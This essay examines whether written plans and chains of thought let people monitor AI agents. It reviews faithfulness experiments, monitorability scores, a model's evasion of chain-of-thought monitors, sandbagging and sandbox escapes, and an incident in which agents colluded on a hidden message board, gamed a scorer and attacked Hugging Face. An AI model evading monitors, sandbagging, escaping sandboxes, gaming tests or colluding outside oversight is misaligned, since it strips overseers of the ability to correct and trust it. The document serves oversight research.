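The reasoning that the model kept appears to be text. OpenAI describes it as private messages that the model writes before it replies or uses a tool. These messages stay in the conversation history, but customers don't see them. It is less clear whether the result of compaction is text. OpenAI's documentation calls it an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". According to a section of the documentation that a user posted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response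 ID*, compaction keeps the user's own messages as they are and replaces everything else with one encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding".

The encrypted item could hold an ordinary summary in words, or it could hold activations or some other code that nobody can read. OpenAI does say that "we summarize it and continue" when a conversation gets too long, but the public documentation leaves both possibilities open. If the item is text, OpenAI can monitor it, even though encryption prevents the firm's finance manager from reading it. If it holds activations, the agent has an unreadable memory between calls, and its opaque serial depth has no fixed limit.

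A large part of the gain probably came from a better record of what had happened in the game, rather than from preserved reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none (the bottom row of the table), Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately, so this explanation is an inference.

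### Giving the agent a better text memory

The Standard harness is also a poor example of what text can do, because a model that can keep only a few notes has to guess which details will matter later. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to guess by having the scaffold log every action, along with the agent's short statement of its plan and the resulting board. The log can exceed 100,000 lines, far too many to read at every turn, so the agent searches it with code. One agent wrote a simulator of a game and replayed every logged action through it to check whether the rules it had inferred predicted the boards it had seen.

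Fox and colleagues tested the same coding agent with and without the log. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points across several leading models. With Claude Fable 5 and no tight limit on actions, the agent with the log scored 97.4%, counting the better of two attempts at each game. It did about as well as scaffolds designed specifically for these games and used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. On NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 actions, the agent scored up to 2.2 times as high with the log as without it.

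These agents also kept recent material in their context, so they didn't rely on files alone. Strands Agents, which publishes software for building agents, adapted the method in a way that comes closer to testing files alone. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* includes code that creates a new agent for every call. Information passes from each call to the next through the log, scripts and other files in a shared folder. With Claude Opus 5, this setup scored 99.95% on the 25 public games, compared with 30.16% for the same model on the official leaderboard.

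That comparison is imperfect because the claim is the vendor's own and the leaderboard uses different games, which ARC Prize keeps private. Anyone can study the public games and tune a scaffold to them. The agent could also run code, and wrote 734 scripts, so the result can't be credited to its memory alone. Scaffolds that fit one game too closely can be useless on others. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

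Still, if the result holds up, then on games of this kind an agent that keeps only files between calls can match one that keeps OpenAI's hidden state. That would mean the Standard harness did badly because its text left out too much, and that writing more down would fix it.

However, the text that worked was a complete log of what had happened, which is hardly a plan. Fox and colleagues found that further aids, such as tools for writing notes, added little once the agent had this log. An agent that can search the log has less need of a twenty-line plan like the billing agent's, but a finance manager who wants to know where the project is heading would have to search the log too.

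### What the writing costs

The most obvious drawback of written plans is that they use more tokens. An agent that starts every call from a file has to reread it and work out where it is, as GPT-5.6 Sol did before every move under the official harness. Voting multiplies token use, and the Towers of Hanoi system made at least three calls for each of its million moves. An agent can use fewer tokens by keeping a complete log and reading only the relevant part, but it then needs a good idea of what to look for.

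Writing also takes time. Calls that vote on the same step can run in parallel, but a step that depends on the last one has to wait for it. At one second per move, the Towers of Hanoi would take twelve days no matter how many computers the researchers used. The delay hardly matters for a twelve-week software project, but an agent that trades on a stock exchange or steers a vehicle wouldn't have time to stop and write.

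Summaries lose details, and Fox and colleagues point out that a detail's importance may become clear only in hindsight. If the billing agent's week-2 summary omits that the old system rounds half-pennies upwards, nobody will notice the omission until the invoices disagree in week 8. A full log keeps any fact that appeared in the agent's inputs or actions, but it doesn't capture conclusions that the model reached in its activations and never wrote down.

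Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. People get better at a task partly by developing a feel for it that they can't explain. After two months with a firm's records, a human bookkeeper can tell at a glance that an invoice looks wrong. The billing agent's weights don't change during the job, so on its two hundredth call it has only as much of this feel as it wrote down during earlier calls. If developers let agents learn on the job by updating their weights, those agents could have an advantage that no plan file would match, but people couldn't read what they had learned.

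Pressure to save tokens can make the text harder to follow. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which record a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms in one of the games. A person who knows the game can decipher this, but the shorthand saves tokens by leaving out the words that would explain it to anyone else.

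### Whether end-to-end systems will win anyway

Sceptics of externalized planning expect these drawbacks to outweigh its benefits in the long run. They argue that, throughout the history of AI, systems with readable parts have repeatedly lost to larger systems trained end to end. In their view, hand-designed components often give the best results for a while because they make up for something current models do badly. Then a bigger model learns to do the whole task in its own internal representations, and the components limit its performance.

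Anthropic's experience with its scaffolds fits this pattern. Its engineers cleared the context to stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, and they warn that such measures become outdated as models improve. The whole loop could also become outdated if future models can keep weeks of work in their own context and no longer need to be told to take one step at a time.

Defenders reply that readable agents don't have to outperform other agents at every task. A system that controls a fusion reactor would be at a hopeless disadvantage if it had to explain every adjustment in English. But programming, mathematical proof and much remote work already take place in text, so an agent that reasons in words uses the same medium as the job. Success in those fields could be enough to transform the economy.

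This reply is partly right, but it treats the product of the work and the thinking behind it as the same thing. A contract is a text, yet the lawyer who drafted it may have rejected a clause because of a hunch about how the other side would react. An agent could likewise produce readable code from plans it kept in an unreadable form. The reply does show that text can carry much of the reasoning in these fields, because people have long used it to hand complicated projects to one another.

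Defenders can also point to the cost of training. To train an agent end to end on twelve-week projects, a developer needs to run a great many of them, and each is scored only once, at the end. It is cheaper to train a model on short pieces of work and let a scaffold connect them. The plan would then stay in files until training on long projects became affordable. Simulated projects that run much faster than real ones would weaken this advantage.

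Commercial pressure already favours keeping some state that customers can't read. OpenAI recommends retained reasoning and compaction to developers who want the best performance, and uses both in its own products. The Strands result suggests that a firm might do just as well with a searchable text log instead, but it would have to build and test the log itself, while OpenAI's version comes with the model.

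## Whether the written reasoning drives what the agent does

The finance manager reads in the plan file that the agent will switch systems in week 11, because the fixes should be finished by week 6 and both systems must then run side by side for a month. Premise 3 requires this text to drive what the agent does. If the agent would pick week 11 whatever the file contained, or had another reason that it left out, the manager would learn little from the file.

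Written reasoning is faithful if it matches the computation behind the agent's action. This requires that the agent uses the text, that the text is complete, and that its words have their ordinary meaning. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

An agent uses its text if changing the text would change what it does. The billing agent might use its activations to compare the possible weeks, choose week 11, and only then write a full and accurate account of the comparison. If someone changed "week 6" to "week 9" in that account, the agent would still choose week 11.

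Written reasoning is complete if it includes everything that affected the agent's decision. Suppose the agent writes that it will store the discount rules in its own format because that format loads quickly. The format does load quickly, and the agent would have rejected a slow one. But the agent also favoured it because nobody else can maintain it, and left that reason out.

Text means what it says if it affects the agent through its ordinary meaning. Farquhar and colleagues trained loan agents whose summaries fail this condition, because a summary's gloomy tone conveyed to the next call that the applicant was English. Similarly, the billing agent could write "customer notes tidied" as a signal for later calls to keep some extra access.

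### Four ways to test a chain of thought

Researchers test these claims by interfering with the reasoning, or with the question that comes before it.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that counts against the text | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Stops the reasoning partway and makes the model answer | The answer is the same as after the full reasoning | The model uses the text |
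| Inserting an error | Changes a step and lets the model continue | The answer doesn't reflect the changed step | The model uses the text |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning | The answer changes | The text means what it says |
| Planting a hint | Adds a clue to the question | The clue changes the answer, but the reasoning doesn't mention it | The text is complete |

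In the billing example, an experimenter could stop the model after two sentences about the schedule and make it name a week. If it names week 11 as reliably as it does after a full page, it didn't need the rest of the page.

Lanham and colleagues applied the first three tests to Claude models in 2023. They found that the models' dependence on their written reasoning varied substantially from task to task, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion weights depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. The larger ones may have been able to answer more of the questions without it. In the same year, Turpin and colleagues introduced a version of the hint test that compared similar questions differing in some biasing feature. According to the forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness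 is overstated*, the feature affected the answers, but none of the reasoning mentioned it.

Inserting text into a model's reasoning can understate how much the reasoning matters. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone. They added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to the model's reasoning. Some were handwritten, and others were chosen for their meaning from many possible next sentences the model generated. The handwritten sentences had no effect on the text around them in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences, which also changed the final decision far more. A model may ignore a handwritten sentence because it doesn't fit the rest of its reasoning, so a failed edit is weak evidence that the text doesn't matter.

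### What models leave out when a hint sways them

The best-known hint experiment is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic and professional knowledge, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. To each question they added one of six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, code for grading the answer, or information from unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space.

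Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of that share.

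DeepSeek-R1 now scored 74.8%. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's 39% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition makes a large difference even within Young's own data:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to a Claude Sonnet 4 judge | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
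| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A description of the grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The Claude judge counted a hint only if the reasoning relied on it to reach the answer, while the phrase search accepted any mention. The models evidently mentioned the professor almost every time, but often did not make clear that the professor's opinion had decided their answer. A disclosure rate therefore depends as much on how disclosure is defined as on the model.

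By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. A plan file is closer to a final answer than to a chain of thought, since the agent writes it for a later reader. If the scaffold keeps the file and discards the chain of thought, it may discard the only record of what influenced the agent.

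Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A transformer does many things in parallel, and a sequential written account has to leave most of them out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The objection is fair if the question is whether a model uses its written reasoning. It is less reassuring to someone looking for a hidden reason, who needs to rule out omissions.

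The manager could also ask the agent why it did something, but that works worse than reading its reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the scientist lists. They then inserted a thought into the reasoning saying that the model hated humans and must avoid Einstein. Across 50 such questions, the share of lists with the expected item fell to 26.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 8% for two Qwen models, so the models clearly used the inserted text. But when asked why the item was missing, DeepSeek-R1 gave the real reason 5.1% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 1%. They usually invented a respectable reason, such as wanting more diverse fields.

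### Reasoning that a model needs

Most hints in these experiments are easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is A" can pick A without writing any steps, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. Korbak and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests mostly use simple questions and generally don't separate what a model must write from what it merely tends to write.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, redesigned the test to separate the two in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which a model can't easily guess, and kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model solved such a problem after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

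The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a software project stating that the answer was the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. To use it, a model has to count the 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056. For each clue, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer when it had to respond without written reasoning. They called a clue trivial if that probability was at least 99%, and said it required a chain of thought if the probability was at most 1%. The three kinds of clue they had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model they tested.

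The three models tested, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, did not reliably state that they were using a clue, even when the clue was difficult to use. But METR also applied a looser standard. A chain of thought meets it by mentioning the clue or showing every major step of working it out. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed this standard, and thought it might have mislabeled them.

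The looser standard allows a model to lie about where an idea came from. In METR's example, a model given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" passes if it writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then wonders what 16 plus 7 makes. A reader can follow the calculation and would probably find the dream suspicious. In the billing example, the equivalent would be a model that fully explains how to keep control of the discount rules but falsely gives "better performance" as the purpose.

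METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, because without it Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may also have made the models more open. However, the results held up when the researchers made modest attempts to get the models to disguise their reasoning. A month earlier, Emmons and colleagues (2025) had made the same distinction between reasoning that a model needs to compute its answer and reasoning that only accompanies the answer.

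Cutting the reasoning short shows the same divide. As in the experiments by Xu, Yu and colleagues, the models in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) could already answer many recall questions at the very start of their reasoning, but on the harder GPQA questions their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as they wrote. Detecting an answer early also doesn't prove that the model has settled on it. In experiments on arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the model's preferred answer usually became reliably correct only near the end of the chain of thought. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a failed attempt to read a small model's MMLU answers early. A quarter of the way through, a probe was right 29.4% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common letter, although the probe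 was weaker than those earlier researchers had used.

### From puzzles to plans

METR's hard clues resemble a plan in that each step uses the result of the last. But a plan also has to keep guiding the agent through many actions, while tool results arrive and the model tends to fall back on familiar routines. Researchers have tested smaller parts of this problem, but they have run few experiments on plans that agents write for themselves, and none of the studies here follows such a plan through weeks of work.

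Part of this question is whether an agent does what it has just decided. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and end their reasoning with a labelled decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from that decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek's reasoning model 1.4%. When Wang instead used a program to infer the decision from phrases in Haiku's reasoning, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4%, mostly because the program counted options Haiku had rejected as its decision.

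Haiku's decisions followed less reliably from its reasons. In one hand, it estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. It restated a rule to raise the bet whenever the first figure exceeded the second by more than five points, but then chose only to match the bet, because its hand was "marginal". Haiku made 218 errors of this kind, all but one of them too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the errors. So if the billing plan includes the rule "switch once fewer than ten invoices differ", the manager can expect the agent to do what it announces, but the announcement may not follow from the rule.

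The manager may also want to correct a plan, and *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such corrections. Twelve models filled in checklists, scoring sheets or traces of a computer program, then gave a verdict that was supposed to follow from them by a fixed rule. The researchers edited this intermediate text and asked for the verdict again. On a fact-checking task, the first verdict matched the model's own checklist in about 72% of cases on average, but the new verdict also matched the edited checklist in only 49% of all cases.

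Qwen3-235B had the largest drop, from 74% to 16%, when it traced programs. It could see the program, so it could work out the output without the edited trace, and ignoring a false trace is arguably good behaviour. The models relied less on the intermediate text where they could solve the task directly. More worrying for the manager, they were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that fixed an error. The problem largely disappeared when a software tool derived the verdict from the text. A scaffold could likewise read the plan's NEXT line and give the agent only customers G to M.

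*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined longer sequences of actions, using 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. The researchers removed, added or reordered steps in this plan and recorded what the agents did.

Every model fixed fewer bugs without a plan, so the plan did make a difference. But the agents also followed routines learned in training. Devstral-small, a coding model, kept reproducing bugs before fixing them even when the plan put that step afterwards. Two DeepSeek models often skipped steps in the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models, which fits the researchers' suspicion that a plan loses influence as other text accumulates. A scaffold that starts each call from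 the plan file gives these reminders automatically.

Agents may also make little use of a summary's content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the stored experience that agents consult before a new task. Replacing detailed records of past runs with irrelevant ones hurt performance badly on most tasks, but replacing condensed lessons with strings of symbols usually made little difference, even for agents that had no other record. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to vague lessons and partly to tasks the models could already do.

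These two results are weaker evidence against the billing plan than they look. A coding model already knows how to fix bugs, and an agent can do without a lesson such as "check your work". But no model knows from training that customers A to F are done or that the new system miscounts discounts that start mid-month. The agent has to get such facts from the file, so it is much more likely to use them. It is more likely to ignore the file's general advice, including a rule like "ask the finance manager before any change to live records", and act out of habit.

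An agent can also drift from its goal during a long run. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens and found some drift in every agent tested, especially under pressure from competing goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents managing a simulated hedge fund mostly resisted such pressure, but they often continued in the wrong direction when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. A plan file could pass on drift just as it passes on mistakes.

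### Plans need text more than motives do

The blackmail scenario let Macar and colleagues compare the effect of a written plan with that of a written motive. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model continue 100 times from that point. If the same idea came back later, they kept removing it until it no longer reappeared.

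Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after one to four removals, and the models acted almost exactly the same without them. Sentences that worked out the plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, had a much larger effect on what the models did. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation probably wasn't driving the blackmail. But a motive that acted through the model's activations would produce the same result, because the model wouldn't need to write it down.

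A motive can also influence reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains of thought in which a hint had changed the answer but the model hadn't mentioned it. They copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with a gradual rise. No single sentence contained an obvious mistake. The hint had affected which facts the model recalled and how often it reconsidered, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often. A model call that favoured its own format for the discount rules could bias a plan file in this way, and later calls would inherit the bias without sharing its motive.

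A model may make small choices before it writes any text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's activations whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the model toward the other choice, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often then justified the new choice in its chain of thought.

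Choosing one file format over another takes far fewer steps than a scheme to exploit the format. METR's results suggest that today's models would have to write out the steps of such a scheme, though they might give a false reason for them. The manager can therefore trust the plan file more as a guide to what the agent will do than as an explanation of why.

To find the agent's motive, it helps to change the situation and see whether its choices change. Researchers test for hiring bias by giving a model the same résumé under different names, because the model's written reasoning almost never mentions the candidate's race or sex. The manager could offer the agent a second format that loads just as fast and anyone can maintain, and see which it picks.

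## What a reader of the plans can catch

The finance manager can catch a problem if the plan shows it in time, even if the plan doesn't fully explain why the agent acts as it does. If the agent writes that it will save time by storing the discount rules in a format nobody else can edit, the manager can object without knowing whether speed was the real reason.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specific property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The monitor is usually another language model, and for chain-of-thought monitorability it reads the agent's written reasoning. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the writer, so perfectly faithful reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that doesn't know French. Reasoning that leaves a lot out can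 still reveal a bad plan.

### How to score a monitor

Suppose a developer runs 100 test projects in which the billing agent secretly skips a check, and 100 in which it works honestly. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 80 of the bad projects and 10 of the honest ones. Its true positive rate is 80%, and its true negative rate, the share of honest projects it leaves alone, is 90%. Guan and colleagues multiply the two:

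$$0.8\times0.9=0.72$$

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0.

Plain accuracy would be misleading because a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate if only one project in a hundred is bad. The product doesn't depend on how common bad behaviour is, so it allows a fair comparison between a model that cheats often and one that rarely does.

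For the same reason, the manager can't tell from the score how far to trust an alarm. If 10 out of 10,000 real projects were bad, the monitor above would flag 8 of the bad ones and 999 honest ones. Guan and colleagues did not tune their monitors to keep false alarms low on ordinary work, though they think the false-alarm rate is probably lower there than in their tests.

To compute the score, researchers need to know what the agent really did. The study's 13 evaluations establish this in three ways:

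- In some, the outcome settles it. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's program still passes every test, the agent must have cheated.
- In others, experts list every known way to solve a mathematics or physics problem whose answer is hard to guess. An agent with the right answer almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.
- The rest work like the hint tests. The researchers might add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the agent.

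The third method makes scoring harder, because nobody knows which individual answers the change caused. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint then accounts for at least this share of the hinted answers:

$$\frac{0.85-0.25}{0.85}\approx 71\%$$

A monitor that flags at least 71% of them gets the full score for its true positive rate. This threshold is lenient because a model that follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options would produce the same percentages, and the hint would have caused 94% of its hinted answers. The monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get the full score.

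### What the reasoning adds to the actions

Guan and colleagues varied what a monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, could read. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that read only the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. Monitors that read everything usually did best. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and the researchers considered monitorability quite low when a monitor had only actions or short reasoning to read.

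Reading agents' reasoning helped least when the misbehaviour needed no thought. In one evaluation, the agent's tools failed or vital information was missing, and it could misbehave just by claiming that it had finished the job. Some agents lied without leaving any sign in their reasoning. Similarly, in METR's experiments with clues, models wrote out their working only when the clue was hard to use.

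Extra text can also mislead a monitor. In a few cases from OpenAI's own training runs, an agent's final response fooled the monitor, apparently with text designed to fool the automated grader. The comparison between developers is uncertain because every monitor was an OpenAI model and may have been better at interpreting the style of other OpenAI models.

Because longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, developers can run a smaller model that thinks for longer instead of a large model at low reasoning effort. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation a "monitorability tax". For the billing project, it would mean more pages of reasoning and a bigger bill for the same work. The firm could afford that on a twelve-week job, provided a smaller model is good enough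 to do it.

A developer can also give the monitor more compute. Weak monitors caught more when they thought for longer, and the extra thinking helped more if they could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions helped as well. The agent may invent a respectable reason for what it did, as models did in the experiments by Hao and colleagues, but the monitor doesn't have to trust the reply because it also gets the reasoning the agent wrote while preparing it.

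At the end of 2025, Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason to worry about how monitorability was changing as models grew, but that changed within a year.

### What OpenAI found when it tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. According to the card, Astra's chains of thought contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. One reason is that Astra needs fewer tokens to think, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI also found that Astra shortened its reasoning by more than usual when it was attempting something harmful and knew a monitor was reading.

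In further tests, Astra was told to do an ordinary coding job and a secret sabotage task without being noticed. In such tests, it was the first OpenAI model to evade monitors that read only the chain of thought. In a simulated escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, Astra did well against these monitors when set to reason very little, though it occasionally wrote about the escape. In one set of runs with step-by-step guidance, it evaded them reliably until its reasoning reached roughly 10,000 tokens, and much less often beyond that.

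Monitors that also read the actions were much harder to evade. Without guidance, Astra rarely got past any of the monitors in the sabotage tests, except when the testers counted only the most urgent alerts. OpenAI uses monitors that read both reasoning and actions, and Tomek Korbak, then at the company, said they still worked reliably.

An agent's actions are less useful for detecting sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. The only visible sign is a wrong answer, which could also be a genuine mistake. When told to sandbag, Astra could do so without alerting a monitor designed to catch it. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

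OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide long reasoning inside text about something else. It gave the model extra mathematics problems to solve in secret. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read everything and was looking for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can evade monitoring mainly on tasks it can do without writing out the steps.

### The British tests of December 2026

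The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

The largest change was in capability without a chain of thought (no-CoT). Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that recognises the type of problem may solve it much faster than a student would. For the system card, AISI had earlier estimated 30 minutes and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

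An independent estimate is close to both figures. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the difficulty at which Astra succeeds half the time between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers had expected, based on data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

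They also found that Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that must be done one step after another, such as following a chain of look-ups. These tasks resemble the branch puzzle on which GPT-5.4 stopped at seven steps. The older results probably understate how much a model like Astra can work out before it writes anything. This weakens premise 2 for plans of moderate length, though a twelve-week project is still much longer than any of these problems.

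AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and gives no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In another test, agents tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alert, compared with 32% for an unidentified newer model code-named DERWENT and under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes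 that needed the most complicated actions.

These results indicate how much protection remains if the written reasoning becomes useless and people have to rely on actions. They don't measure how well anyone can read plans, because the monitor wasn't given any. AISI believes monitoring still works best where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

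### A plan in 70,000 messages

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and wrote down much of their planning as they went. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

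Each agent was supposed to work alone, but on 8 July one that was stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that all of them could reach. About 1,200 agents eventually used this store as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that these agents posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

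The board served as a plan file for a project nobody had assigned. Agents recorded findings, divided the work and marked who owned each job. One agent, whose name began with PHASEONE, sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received work originating with this agent. Agents also posted words such as HOLD and STOP to control one another's actions. The agents could coordinate only through writing, and what they wrote clearly changed what others did.

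The text let the investigators reconstruct what the agents were trying to do. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, says the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check or hide the evidence of cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Someone who saw only the stolen credentials and copied data could easily have concluded the opposite.

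The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some recognised that they were overstepping, and one wrote in its chain of thought, "This is arguably unauthorized."

### Readable, but not read in time

OpenAI's timeline begins almost two months before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. The security team closed one of the routes that agents had exploited and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the board. But the leaders of that response didn't know about the board or how much it mattered, and the tests resumed.

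Agents set up a new board on the evening of 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A monitor reading the board would have had more than two days to stop the attack. On 19 July, after the attack, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring detected unusual use of credentials, and that alert led the company to the agents.

OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. After the incident, it reviewed the agents' chains of thought with monitors it had improved using the investigation's earlier findings. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model, so the warning signs were in the text before the July tests began. OpenAI says it is now putting much more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring to intervene sooner.

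In the billing project, a readable plan therefore protects the firm only if someone with the authority to stop the work reads it before the agent acts. The monitorability score does not account for this. A monitor that recognises a bad project from its complete record scores the same whether the decisive sentence appeared in week 2 or after the damage in week 11.

### What makes a long plan hard to read

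One difficulty is the amount of text. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, some of which went on experiments. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

Even a good monitor is likely to raise a false alarm over a long project. Suppose the billing agent makes 200 calls and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of honest projects, assuming the errors are independent. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces this to 18%, but a monitor that flags fewer calls will usually miss more dishonest ones. If the finance manager gets false alarms on most projects, a real alarm may receive little attention.

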